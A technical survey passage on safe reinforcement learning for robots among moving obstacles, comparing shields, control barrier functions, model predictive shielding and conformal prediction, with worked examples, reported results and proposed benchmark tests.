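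The shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agents never learned to avoid it well. Their reward stayed low, and the number of captures rose steadily throughout training.

This is good evidence that a shield can speed up learning as well as prevent accidents, since a shielded agent can concentrate on finding the goal. But the shielded agents had more information, because their shield was built from a complete model of every possible move, while the unshielded agents had to learn about the adversary by being caught. The adversary also kept to its patrol and did not target the agent's weak points, so the experiment did not test the shield against the worst case that its proof covers.

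The shield requires a correct list of the moves the adversary could make, but not a prediction of which ones it will choose. MiniGridSafe's generated model always lists the possible moves correctly. To test a shield built on a wrong list, a researcher can change the text file from which TempestPy reads the game. For example, they could generate the file from a grid where the adversary moves one cell per turn, then run the resulting shield in a grid where the adversary sometimes moves two.

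Applying the method to the arena is harder because TempestPy stores every state separately, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small models. A grid with 0.1 m spacing gives about 85 million pairs of positions for the two discs, and it also distorts the obstacle's speed. An obstacle that can move one cell in every 0.1 s step has a top speed of 1 m/s instead of 0.6 m/s, which makes it as fast as the robot. A spacing of 0.02 m fits both speeds, at five cells per step for the robot and three for the obstacle, but gives about 51 billion pairs.

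### Barrier functions for continuous motion

A control barrier function (CBF) avoids the grid. The designer chooses a function h of the state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary of the safe set. In the arena, a natural choice is the clearance between the two discs. A filter then restricts the robot's commands so that

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. With γ = 1 per second, the clearance may shrink at up to 2 m/s when it is 2 m, at up to 0.2 m/s when it is 0.2 m, and not at all when it reaches zero. At each step, the filter finds the command closest to the learner's that meets this condition. It does so by solving a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can usually solve very quickly.

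The obstacle's motion also changes the clearance, and the filter cannot control that motion. In the worst case the obstacle heads straight for the robot at 0.6 m/s, so the robot must move away at a speed of at least 0.6 − h m/s, where h is the clearance in metres. At a clearance of 0.2 m it must retreat at 0.4 m/s, and at zero clearance at 0.6 m/s. Its top speed is 1 m/s, so it can always do this in open space. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) describes the obstacle's contribution as a "virtual drift" and notes that safety then depends on a limit on the obstacle's speed and on the robot having enough control to overcome the drift.

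Suppose the robot is against one of the arena's walls and the obstacle comes straight at it. The robot cannot move directly away, and moving along the wall does not increase its distance from the obstacle at that instant, so the condition has no solution when the clearance is below 0.6 m. At 0.3 m, the robot could still escape by driving along the wall at full speed, but the filter permits no command and the theorem no longer applies.

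Kim calls a function like this a *candidate* CBF. It becomes valid only when someone proves that the robot has a permitted command within its real limits everywhere in the claimed safe set. Without that proof, the safety guarantee depends on the assumption that a safe controller exists.

The difference matters in practice. Kim trained two navigation policies, one with an ordinary reward and one with an extra penalty for breaking the barrier condition, and tested each with and without a filter. The robot obeyed velocity commands directly, like the one in the arena. These are the shares of 500 test episodes that ended in a collision when there were 20 moving obstacles:

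| Training reward | No filter | Filter during use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| With barrier penalty | 15.6% | 9.8% |

The filter helped more than the penalty, but about one episode in ten still ended in a collision. Kim suggests that the conditions for several obstacles can conflict when the robot's speed is limited, and that a filter acting only every 0.1 s does not match the continuous-time theory. Calling this controller "CBF-based" without reporting the collision rate would make it sound much safer than it was.

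### Deadlines for reaching a moving target

The same kind of function can make a robot arrive somewhere on time. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use it to enforce STL tasks while the robot is learning. The robot has to visit moving targets. It knows each target's current position, velocity and top speed, but not its route.

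For a single target, their barrier function is the time the robot could still waste and reach the target before the deadline:

b = τ − (D + vτ) / (u − w).

Here τ is the time left, D is the current distance to the target, v is the target's top speed, u is the robot's top speed, and w is the strongest disturbance that might push the robot back. The formula assumes the target moves away for all the remaining time.

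Suppose the target is 4 m away and moves at up to 0.2 m/s, with 8 s left. The robot's top speed is 1 m/s and the disturbance is at most 0.1 m/s. The worst-case distance is 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6 m, and the robot is sure of covering 0.9 m each second. It therefore needs up to 5.6/0.9 ≈ 6.22 s, which leaves about 1.78 s of slack. The slack one second later depends on what both of them do:

| During that second | New distance | New slack |
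|---|---|---|
| Robot approaches at 0.9 m/s, target stays still | 3.1 m | 2.00 s |
| Robot approaches at 0.9 m/s, target flees | 3.3 m | 1.78 s |
| Robot gets no closer, target stays still | 4.0 m | 1.00 s |
| Robot gets no closer, target flees | 4.2 m | 0.78 s |

The learner can optimise its own reward while there is plenty of slack, but the filter increasingly steers the robot towards the target as the slack runs out. For a sequence of targets, the formula also subtracts the worst-case travel time between them, and the filter acts on whichever task has the least slack. This is why Yüksel and colleagues call the method a *sequential* CBF.

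If no command within the robot's speed limit satisfies the condition, the filter's program relaxes the condition by an amount ε, which is heavily penalised in the optimisation. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the robot is then late by at most ε/γ. However, the program sets ε during the run, so the theorem does not give a maximum delay in advance.

They tested the method in two simulations with episodes of 300 steps, and averaged the learning curves over ten training runs:

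- **Two moving chargers.** The robot had to visit either charger within every window of 90 steps. It met this requirement in 99.56% of cases during learning.
- **Two randomly moving targets and a charger on a circular route.** The robot had to reach the first target within 60 steps and the second between steps 150 and 180, stay at each for 10 steps, and visit the charger at least every 110 steps. It met the full specification in 95.2% of cases during learning.

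Most of the failures were late arrivals. The robot also earned less reward than one without STL tasks because it had to keep leaving the area where it earned reward. Each training episode began in a state from which the task was achievable even in the worst case, so the success rates would probably be lower with unrestricted starting positions.

The moving objects in these simulations are places to visit, so the results are not evidence about avoiding obstacles. The designer adds a target's possible movement to the distance but has to subtract an obstacle's. Relaxing the condition is also more dangerous with obstacles, because a robot that reaches a charger three steps late still charges its battery, but one that relaxes its clearance at the last moment may hit something.

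The arena would need a sequential control barrier function for reaching the blue and green regions and another barrier for avoiding the obstacle. These would conflict whenever the obstacle was in the blue region, so the designer would have to let the controller miss the deadline. A benchmark should therefore report late arrivals separately from collisions.

### Simulating an escape before each action

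Model predictive shielding (MPS) checks actions by simulation and needs neither a grid nor a formula for the safe set. The designer supplies a backup policy, such as braking. Before each action, the program simulates the action and then the backup policy for a set number of steps. If the simulated robot reaches a state where it can remain safe, the real robot may take the action. Otherwise it follows the backup policy.

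This method's weakness is that the backup policy does not take the task into account. A robot that brakes whenever it meets an obstacle may never find a way around it. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a planner. In this version, called DMPS, when the shield rejects an action, the planner searches five steps ahead for a sequence of moves that keeps an escape available and makes progress on the task. The planner uses the learner's estimate of what happens after those five steps, and the learner trains on the planner's moves. If the planner finds no such sequence, the backup policy takes over as before.

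Banerjee and colleagues tested DMPS in four scenes with moving obstacles, each with two types of robot. In one scene, obstacles moved in small circles along the robot's path. In the others, the robot had to reach a goal behind one or two rotating circular walls by passing through a small gap in each. The table shows the results for a robot that can accelerate in any direction. The return is the total reward in an episode.

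| Scene | Shield activations per episode, DMPS | Shield activations per episode, MPS | Return, DMPS | Return, MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling obstacles | 9.3 | 144.1 | 13.2 | −1.3 |
| One rotating wall | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two rotating walls | 4.5 | 28.3 | 12.7 | 11.5 |
| Two thicker rotating walls | 24.2 | 239.8 | 13.0 | −0.9 |

The planner helped most where simple braking left the robot stuck. It made less difference for a robot with two driven wheels among the circling obstacles, where activations fell only from 144.9 to 105.2. Across all eight combinations, the tabulated figures average 21 activations per episode for DMPS and 90 for MPS. (The paper's text gives 24.7 and 124.1, which do not match its table.)

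Three methods without a shield had negative returns in every moving scene. One of them, TD3, had no violations with the two thicker walls, but its return was −4.1. According to Banerjee and colleagues, heavy penalties led such policies to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

The obstacles in these scenes are fully modelled. They move deterministically, the policy observes how far each has turned, and the shield simulates their exact future positions. To use DMPS in the arena, a designer would have to replace that simulation with a check against every position the obstacle could reach. The planner's speed is also a problem, because it took 0.4 s per step in unoptimised Python, and the arena's obstacle could move 0.24 m in that time.

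### A barrier function used only in training

*DODGER* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy with a CBF filter and then removes the filter. The policy guides a Unitree G1 humanoid robot among moving obstacles. It outputs accelerations and a turning rate, while a separate pretrained controller moves the robot's legs.

CBF-RL, an earlier method, filters the policy's commands during training. Park and colleagues argue that the policy then rarely experiences the consequences of its mistakes. In DODGER, the filter calculates a safer command, but the simulated robot carries out the policy's original one. The policy receives a penalty that grows with the difference between the two commands. Breaking the barrier condition also reduces the positive rewards that count towards its return.

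The barrier uses relative velocity as well as distance, so a nearby obstacle that is moving away restricts the robot less than one that is approaching. It assumes each obstacle keeps its current velocity, which is a prediction rather than a worst-case limit. Nothing filters the policy's commands after training, so DODGER offers no guarantee.

Park and colleagues trained the policy in simulation with 20 obstacles and counted it as converged when its average success rate over three consecutive evaluations reached 95%.

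| Method | Obstacles up to 0.6 m/s | Obstacles up to 0.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| DODGER | Converged after 114 million steps | Converged after 536 million steps |
| CBF-RL, penalising only the most critical obstacle | Converged after 277 million steps | 88.5% success after 1,200 million steps |
| CBF-RL, adding up penalties for all obstacles | 72.3% success after 600 million steps | 0.4% success after 1,200 million steps |

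The policy normally observed at most ten obstacles at once. When the researchers removed that cap for evaluation, the policy succeeded in 97.27% of episodes. They did not divide the failures into collisions and timeouts, so the violation rate is unknown.

That division can matter a great deal. When Park and colleagues trained the policy with a different barrier function, it succeeded in 23% of episodes and timed out in 76%, but collided in only 1%.

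DODGER's results show that a policy can learn much of what a filter would enforce, but not that the filter is unnecessary. In Kim's crowd experiment, even the policy trained with a barrier penalty collided less often when a filter stayed on. A benchmark should therefore run a policy like DODGER's with and without a filter, and report how many collisions the filter prevents and how many fewer tasks the policy completes with it.

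### What zero collisions show

If a theorem is correct and its assumptions hold in the simulator, a collision is impossible. A thousand collision-free runs therefore show that the code matches the theorem and that the assumptions hold in the simulator. They provide no evidence that a real person or forklift will stay within the 0.6 m/s limit.

Runs in which obstacles stay within the assumed limit are still worth doing, because a safety proof does not rule out programming errors. A programmer might confuse a radius with a diameter, use an obstacle position that is one step old, or let the filter fail silently when its optimisation problem has no solution. Any collision in these runs is a sign of such an error or of an unstated assumption in the proof.

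Zero collisions are even weaker evidence when the task is easy. In another of Kim's experiments, a robot that could change velocity instantly had no collisions in 100 trials of crossing a 10 m by 10 m area with ten fixed obstacles, whether it used a CBF or simply checked that its next position was clear. A robot that controlled its acceleration, and so could not stop instantly, collided in 87% to 93% of trials with the simple check. With a CBF, it collided in 0% to 82% of trials, depending on the tuning and top speed. Kim notes that collisions clearly show a tuning is invalid for the conditions tested, but that a lack of collisions does not prove it valid.

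The arena's robot also reaches its commanded velocity immediately, so only the moving obstacle makes safety difficult. A designer who wants results that apply to heavier robots should add an acceleration limit. With a limit of 1 m/s², a robot travelling at 1 m/s needs 0.5 m to stop.

A scoring program should count collisions separately even for a controller with a safety proof. Banerjee and colleagues reported shield activations for the provably safe methods and violations only for the others, so readers cannot confirm from the results table that the shields worked. Recording how often a safety filter changed a command and how often it had no valid one also helps. Park and colleagues report that their filter found a solution in 99.6% of attempts during training. It made 50 attempts per simulated second, so it failed about once every five simulated seconds on average. These failures did little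 harm in DODGER, where the filter only gives advice, but they would matter if the robot relied on the filter for safety.

### Breaking the assumption on purpose

A more informative test makes the obstacle faster than the controller assumes. The designer can test different things by separately varying the obstacle speed limit given to the controller and the obstacle's actual top speed.

| Assumed limit | Actual top speed | What a collision indicates | What an unfinished task indicates |
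|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s | A fault in the code, the simulator or the proof | The controller's usual caution, or a blocked goal |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.8 m/s | The controller could not absorb the extra speed | A harder task, or a controller that stops working properly |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.6 m/s | A fault in the code, the simulator or the proof | If more common than with a 0.6 m/s limit, the cost of extra caution |

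The designer can predict how far an obstacle can exceed the assumed speed limit before the safety proof stops applying. Suppose the controller makes plans that last T seconds and keeps m metres of clearance beyond what the limit requires. An obstacle that exceeds the limit by e m/s can get up to eT metres closer than planned, so the plan is still sure to be safe if eT is less than m. For example, with an assumed limit of 0.6 m/s and a margin of 0.1 m, the controller can tolerate an obstacle moving at just under 0.7 m/s if plans last 1 s, or just under 0.8 m/s if they last 0.5 s.

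Collisions may begin only well above that speed, because most obstacles do not take the most dangerous route. The test should therefore include an obstacle that pursues the robot. Testing at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 m/s would show whether safety declines gradually or suddenly. Above 1 m/s the obstacle is faster than the robot and can eventually catch it in a walled arena, so collisions at those speeds are weak evidence against a controller. The test should use the same starting positions and random seeds for every controller.

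The other half of the test measures how much an overly cautious limit restricts the robot. The obstacle keeps to 0.6 m/s while the assumed limit rises. At an assumed 0.6 m/s, the region that the robot must avoid one second after an observation covers about 3.8 m². At 1 m/s it covers about 7.1 m², nearly twice as much. If the robot uses the clearance as its barrier function, 1 m/s is also the highest assumed limit it can handle, because at zero clearance it must retreat as fast as the obstacle might advance, and its own top speed is 1 m/s.

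*SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) describes both sides of this trade-off for a drone that plans its route without reinforcement learning. The planner finds corridors that no obstacle can enter if it stays within an assumed speed limit. An obstacle that exceeds the limit may enter the drone's corridor. Raising the limit shrinks the corridors, and if the limit is too high, the planner cannot find a route. The drone succeeded in every run of the main simulations with moving obstacles, where the planner received the obstacles' exact positions and used limits suited to their known speeds. These runs confirm that the method works under its assumptions, but they do not measure how it fails when those assumptions are false.

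In DODGER, Park and colleagues accidentally tested a policy slightly beyond its training range. They had trained it with obstacles moving at up to 0.8 m/s, then ran it on a real robot among five pedestrians. The robot's sensors estimated one pedestrian's speed at 0.895 m/s, and the robot reached its goal without a collision. This is encouraging, but a single run with an estimated speed cannot show where the policy would start to fail. The simulations do not show this either, because the researchers retrained the policy for faster obstacles before testing it on them.

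A broken assumption can cause failures other than collisions. Georgescu and colleagues point out that a shield built on false assumptions may become too cautious, block useful actions or stop the robot from finishing its task. If a designer checks only for collisions, a controller that freezes as soon as the obstacle speeds up will appear to have passed.

Benchmarks can test assumptions about the number of obstacles as well as their speed. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) compares filters for a humanoid robot on the same task with 5, 15 and 30 obstacles. With 5 obstacles, most methods avoided collisions. A CBF filter spent the fewest steps in collision with 15, but a different method, SMA, did best with 30. A ranking from one level of crowding may therefore be wrong for another.

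Late detection can be just as serious. In one of Kondo and colleagues' flights with a real drone, the drone's sensors first detected that an obstacle was moving only 1.2 s before its closest approach. Over the next 2.5 s, the planner failed to find a new route in 78% of its attempts, compared with 6.6% during the rest of the flight. The obstacle had stayed within its speed limit, but too little free space remained by the time the planner allowed for its movement. The arena can reproduce this by hiding the obstacle until it is close. When the two discs approach each other at full speed, the gap closes at 1.6 m/s, so revealing the obstacle at a clearance of 1.9 m gives the controller about 1.2 s to react.

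## Testing controllers that learn obstacle behaviour from data

A speed limit of 0.6 m/s covers every move the arena's obstacle could make, including many it never makes. If a designer has recorded the obstacle's behaviour, the robot can leave less room for unlikely moves. The guarantee then becomes probabilistic, such as "no contact in at least 95% of runs", and holds only if the recordings are representative.

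Researchers have developed three main ways of turning recordings into a guarantee.

| Method | What the data supply | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Robust shielding | A range for the probability of each possible move | The true probabilities lie in these ranges |
| Recovery-based shielding | A model that predicts whether a backup controller could still keep the robot safe | The model's stated uncertainty is honest, and the backup controller works |
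| Conformal prediction | The sizes of past prediction errors | New errors come from the same source as the recorded ones |

### Learning the odds of each move

The grid-world shields in the previous section need the exact probability of every random move. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each exact probability with an interval estimated from samples.

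Suppose the obstacle moved left in 10 of 100 samples from one cell of a grid version of the arena. The 95% confidence interval for the probability of that move runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. With 1,000 left moves in 10,000 samples, it runs from 9.4% to 10.6%. A program then computes the shield as if an opponent could pick any probabilities within the intervals. If moving left is dangerous, the shield has to allow for a probability of 17.6% in the first case but only 10.6% in the second, so it becomes less restrictive as the data grow.

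The user writes the safety requirement in LTL and chooses p, the largest acceptable probability of violating it. The shield treats p as a budget for the whole episode, which limits the total risk as a fixed limit on each action would not. It permits an action only if the expected risk afterwards, calculated with the worst probabilities in the intervals, is no more than the remaining budget. Suppose the remaining budget is 5%, and an action has at most a 10% chance of leading to a cell where the risk is 30%, and otherwise leads to one where it is 1%. The worst-case expected risk is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9%, so the shield permits the action.

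In the experiments, the intervals all contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence. If they do, the shield guarantees that every policy obeying it violates the formula with probability at most p, during and after training.

Sampling alone cannot prove that a move is impossible. A move that never occurred in 100 samples could still have a probability of 3.6%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore supply either the list of possible moves or the smallest probability that any possible move can have, so the designer has to know one or the other in advance.

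Tests of the method used a media-streaming problem, a grid world called Color Bomb and the game Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. Pacman most resembles the arena because its ghosts move. The robust shields met the required safety level whenever there were enough samples to build one. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples gave probability intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Shields based on a single best estimate of each probability often earned high rewards, but frequently missed the required level at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so one violation changes the measured violation rate by almost 7 percentage points.

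The arena would need far more data. With 0.1 m spacing, the obstacle can occupy about 9,000 cells, and recording 10,000 samples from each would take 104 days at ten moves per second. Even this estimate assumes the obstacle's next move depends only on its cell, which is false for a disc that travels in straight lines and bounces. If the obstacle also reacts to the robot, the samples must cover about 85 million pairs of robot and obstacle positions.

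### Handing over to a backup controller

In recovery-based shielding, as in model predictive shielding, a backup controller takes over when the learner's next action might prevent the robot from returning to a set of states where it can stay safe. Unlike model predictive shielding, recovery-based shielding can check this with a learned model instead of an exact one.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* uses a learned Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the robot's next state and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The program carries this uncertainty forward over several steps to get a series of ellipsoids that probably contain the robot's future states. It allows the learner's action only if every ellipsoid stays inside the safe region and the last one lies within the set of states where the backup controller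 can keep the robot.

Each step has a small permitted probability of failure, and the sum of these limits bounds the probability of failure over the whole run. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the limit is 0.0001 per step over 1,000 steps, so the proved probability of staying safe throughout is at least 1 − 0.1 = 0.90. This table compares the proved bounds with measured results, including those of two standard methods that limit only the expected number of violations.

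| Test | Proved lower bound | Measured with the shield | Measured, CPO | Measured, PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.98 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 0.90 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.884 |
| Driving round an obstacle, harder layout | 0.98 | 1.000 | 0.939 | 0.000 |
| Keeping to a speed limit on a road | 0.99 | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.000 |
| Hopper | 0.90 | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.000 |

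The shield did better than its bound in every test. This is unsurprising, because the bound is calculated as if every step carried the largest permitted risk, and most steps carry much less. The results are consistent with the theorem but are only a weak test of it.

Only the robot or vehicle moved in these environments. The scores also come from the end of training. Violations occurred earlier, before the model was well calibrated, and the theorem does not cover that period.

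The designer must also supply the backup controller and the set of states within which it can keep the system, which takes some knowledge of dynamics that are assumed to be unknown. For Hopper, the controller was derived from a linear approximation of the simulator's own dynamics. The shield intervened at every step, so the perfect safety score is due entirely to the backup controller.

Moving obstacles would make the backup harder to design. A robot at rest among fixed obstacles stays safe, but in the arena the obstacle can drive into a stationary robot. The set of safe states would therefore have to depend on the obstacle's position and on a limit or prediction for its motion.

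*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains the backup policy too, by minimising the probability that this policy ever violates the safety requirement. An automaton tracks the requirement. In Seaquest, one requirement is that the submarine surfaces within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and tracking it takes an automaton with 31 states.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how the program calculates risk. If the program is given every transition probability, the guarantee holds from the start of training. If it estimates them by counting, the guarantee holds with high probability once the learner has tried every action in every state often enough. The required number of visits grows in proportion to (H/ε)² × |S|, where H is the number of steps within which a danger must become apparent, ε is the tolerated error in the risk, and |S| is the number of states. With H = 10, ε = 0.001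 and 100 states, each state-action pair needs 10 billion visits, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. A third version learns the risks directly without a model, and its proof covers only the limit of infinite training.

When the probabilities were known, RECREG exceeded the required safety level in three of four grid tasks. In a small Pacman game, it scored 0.997 against a requirement of 0.99. In the media-streaming task, it scored 0.951 ± 0.009 against a requirement of 0.96. Chance could explain a gap this small, but a fault in the code could produce the same result.

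Goodall and Belardinelli also tested a neural-network version on images from Seaquest, where the enemies move. It earned more reward than the comparison methods and had a low violation rate, but its guarantee would hold only if the learned model of the game were accurate enough. For one of the two safety requirements, a learner with no safety constraint also had few violations because playing well largely meant meeting the requirement, so a requirement that conflicts with the reward gives a better test.

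### What a learned safety estimate can promise

A program can learn the probability that a given policy, starting from each state, will reach its goal before entering a forbidden state, instead of modelling each move. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to estimate this probability, V. The target value is 1 in a goal state and 0 in a forbidden state. In any other state, it is the network's current estimate for the next state. For the last leg of the arena's task, V would be the probability of satisfying "¬hit U (green ∧ ¬hit)".

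The method needs only a simulator and a policy, but it assumes that every run eventually reaches the goal or a forbidden state. A robot that waits forever beside an occupied blue region breaks this assumption.

In one of their tests, a drone had to overtake an opponent drone safely and pass through a gate first, while random accelerations of up to 2 m/s² disturbed the opponent's flight. To check V, they simulated 4,000 runs from each of 1,000 states. At the usual thresholds, V misclassified fewer unsafe states as safe than a competing method that plans for the worst disturbance. The competing method could do better only with a stricter threshold, which raised its false alarms above 6%. The opponent followed a fixed controller with the same kind of disturbance throughout, so the test does not show how well V works when the opponent behaves in new ways.

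They then used V, which they had trained with disturbances of up to 0.15 m/s, as a shield for Hopper. The robot had to move forward 6 m without falling, and a backup policy took over whenever the predicted probability of success fell below 99%. The table shows the average number of successes in 100 runs.

| Largest disturbance | With the shield | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | 99.1 | 97.1 |
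| 0.15 m/s | 97.2 | 90.8 |
| 0.20 m/s | 91.0 | 83.1 |

The shield helped at every level, but at the training level the robot failed in 2.8% of runs instead of the predicted 1%. Fontanari and colleagues think the main policy, which they had trained for speed, took the robot into states unlike those in V's training data. The results also varied considerably between random seeds, so chance may account for some of the gap.

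Another possible cause would remain even if V were perfect. If the shield returns control to the main policy after each rescue, the robot can run a 1% risk several times in one episode. Three such rescues give a failure probability of 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%. A benchmark should therefore compare predicted probabilities with the outcomes of whole runs, including every change of controller.

The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* separates the properties of a learned safety function that hold by design from those that must be measured. The function is the distance to the nearest detected obstacle minus a correction for the robot's dynamics. The distance is calculated directly, and a neural network learns only the correction, which cannot be negative.

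Suppose a robot approaches a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs 0.5 m to stop, so at a distance of 0.4 m the correct value is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 m, which is unsafe. If the network underestimates the correction as 0.3 m, the value becomes +0.1 m and the robot treats the position as safe even though it can no longer stop in time. But no error in the correction can make the function mark a position inside the wall as safe, because subtracting a non-negative correction cannot make a negative distance positive.

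| Claim | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Positions inside detected obstacles never count as safe | Holds by construction |
| The learned values are close to the exact ones | Measured on test states |
| A safety filter using the function always has a valid command | Needs a separate proof |
| The robot avoids collisions | Measured in simulated and physical runs |

Only the first claim holds regardless of how well the network has learned, and it covers only obstacles the robot has detected. When the robot detects a new one, the safe region can shrink suddenly and leave the robot outside it. The dissertation therefore assumes that undetected obstacles are far enough away for the robot to avoid them once it detects them.

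### Drawing a region around a prediction

Conformal prediction can work with any program that predicts where an obstacle will go. It uses the program's past errors to calculate how much room to leave around the next prediction.

Suppose a program predicts the position of the arena's obstacle one second ahead. The designer records 99 separate runs, measures the prediction error at the same moment in each, and sorts the errors by size. For a 95% region, the rule takes the error in position

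k = ⌈(99 + 1) × 0.95⌉ = 95,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The radius is therefore the 95th smallest error. If the next error comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the probability that it is no larger than the 95th smallest is at least 95%.

If the prediction error is 0.31 m, the robot should keep its centre more than 0.81 m from the predicted position, because the discs touch when their centres are 0.5 m apart. Using only the speed limit, it would have to stay 1.1 m from the obstacle's last observed position.

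The argument requires the 100 errors to be *exchangeable*, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. They don't have to follow any particular distribution. The example uses one error from each run because successive errors within a run are usually not exchangeable. A program that misses a turn, for instance, will often be wrong for several steps.

The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 99 errors that the designer might have recorded. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a formula that applies to a single data set. By that formula, about one set in ten gives a radius that covers less than 92% of new errors. With 999 recorded errors, that threshold rises to about 94%.

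So far, the region covers only one moment. To cover a whole run, the designer can use the largest error in each recorded run as that run's score, then apply the same rule to the 99 scores. The designer can instead divide the permitted 5% among the steps. With 1,000 steps, each gets 0.005%, and the rule needs at least 19,999 recorded runs to give a finite radius.

Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023), in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, applied this idea to a policy that had already finished learning. Their filter is a second neural network, trained to follow the policy's intended path while avoiding the regions around other agents' predicted positions. They tested it with two, four or six moving agents, all controlled by a policy that imitates pedestrians. In 1,000 runs with four agents, they recorded these results:

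| Controller | Collisions | Timeouts | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA3C, a learned policy | 49 | 14 | 7.5 s |
| GA3C with the filter | 10 | 8 | 8.3 s |
| ORCA, a conventional controller | 3 | 27 | 8.7 s |
| ORCA with the filter | 2 | 15 | 8.4 s |

The filter removed most of the learned policy's collisions and reduced timeouts for both controllers. Ten collisions in 1,000 runs match the 1% risk that Strawn and colleagues chose, but this match does not follow from the theorem. The filter learns to avoid the regions through a penalty, so it can still enter one. Their rule also divides the 1% among 80 steps, which requires at least 7,999 calibration runs. They used 1,000, for which the rule gives an infinite radius, so the guarantee does not hold for a whole run with the finite regions used in the experiment.

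In another 1,000 runs, the regions contained the true position 99% of the time. This is weaker than containing it at every step in 99% of runs. If misses were independent, only about 45% of 80-step runs would have no misses.

### When obstacles react to the policy

The assumption most likely to fail is that new obstacle behaviour will resemble the recorded behaviour. The controller itself can cause this failure, because obstacles that react to the robot behave differently when its policy changes, even if the only change is an added safety filter.

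Suppose the arena's obstacle stops whenever the robot comes within 1.5 m, and the designer records it under a cautious policy that always stays 2 m away. The obstacle never stops in these recordings, so a program that assumes constant velocity makes almost no errors except at walls, and the calculated radius may be tiny. A bolder policy then tries to pass close behind the obstacle, which stops. After one second, the obstacle is 0.6 m from its predicted position, on the path the robot expected to be clear.

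Strawn and colleagues assumed that the robot would not change the other agents' behaviour, although the policy controlling those agents was designed to avoid collisions. To check for an effect, they compared prediction errors across four groups of runs, divided by how close the encounters were. The errors were nearly identical in three groups and slightly different in the most distant one, which had fewer runs. This supports the assumption for those agents, but provides little evidence that it would hold for agents that react more strongly.

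*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The radius affects the robot's plan, the plan affects the pedestrian's behaviour, and that behaviour determines the radius the robot needs.

One response is to repeat the calibration until the radii stop changing. Binny and Dixit run the controller, record the other agents, calculate new radii and run the controller again. Suppose that when a robot uses a radius of r metres, the other agents behave in a way that requires a radius of 0.2 + 0.5r metres. Starting from zero, the successive radii are 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.375 m, and they approach 0.40 m. Each of these radii is too small for the behaviour it causes. For example, a robot using 0.20 m needs 0.30 m. This is harmless in simulation, but it makes the method risky for calibrating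 a robot among real people.

Binny and Dixit prove that the process settles if each change in the radius causes a smaller change in the next one. In simulations with two and three interacting agents, their method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want every round to be safe. They start with a radius already known to be large enough, such as 2 m. After each round of recordings, they calculate a new radius and add a margin equal to the most that the next change of plan could shift the pedestrian's path. For example, if changing the robot's commands by 1 m/s can shift that path by at most 1.5 m, and the new plan changes them by at most 0.1 m/s, the margin is 0.15 m.

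This gives a guarantee for each round, but it requires a known limit on how strongly the pedestrian can react. The obstacle that stops at 1.5 m has no such limit, because moving the robot by one millimetre across that threshold changes the obstacle's next step by 6 cm. The method also needs at least 600 recordings after every change of plan to give 95% safety with 95% confidence. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested it on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter, using planned sequences of commands instead of a learned policy. A reinforcement learner may change its policy thousands of times, so it is more practical to calibrate after training ends.

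*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the extra margin to groups of robots and describes two other responses. One gives more weight to recordings that would be likely under the new policy. This can't help in the arena example, because the old recordings contain no stops to reweight. The other adjusts the radius while the robot runs, but guarantees only the long-run average error rate. Over 1,000 steps, a 5% error rate allows 50 misses, and all 50 could occur in the same close encounter.

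Robust shielding avoids this problem if its states include the positions of both robot and obstacle. It learns the probabilities of the obstacle's moves for each pair of positions, and these stay the same whichever policy brought the robot there. However, it needs the enormous amount of data described above, and it still fails if the obstacle's movement depends on earlier encounters or changes over time.

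Behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, road visibility and social norms among the possible causes. A benchmark can separate these changes from the effects of a new policy by calibrating with policy A, then running four tests:

| Policy in use | Obstacle | What a clear drop in coverage indicates |
|---|---|---|
| A | Same rule of motion as in the recordings | A fault in the code or the calibration |
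| B | Same rule, which ignores the robot | A fault in the code or the calibration |
| B | Same rule, which reacts to the robot | The new policy has changed the obstacle's behaviour |
| A | A different rule | The recordings do not represent the new behaviour |

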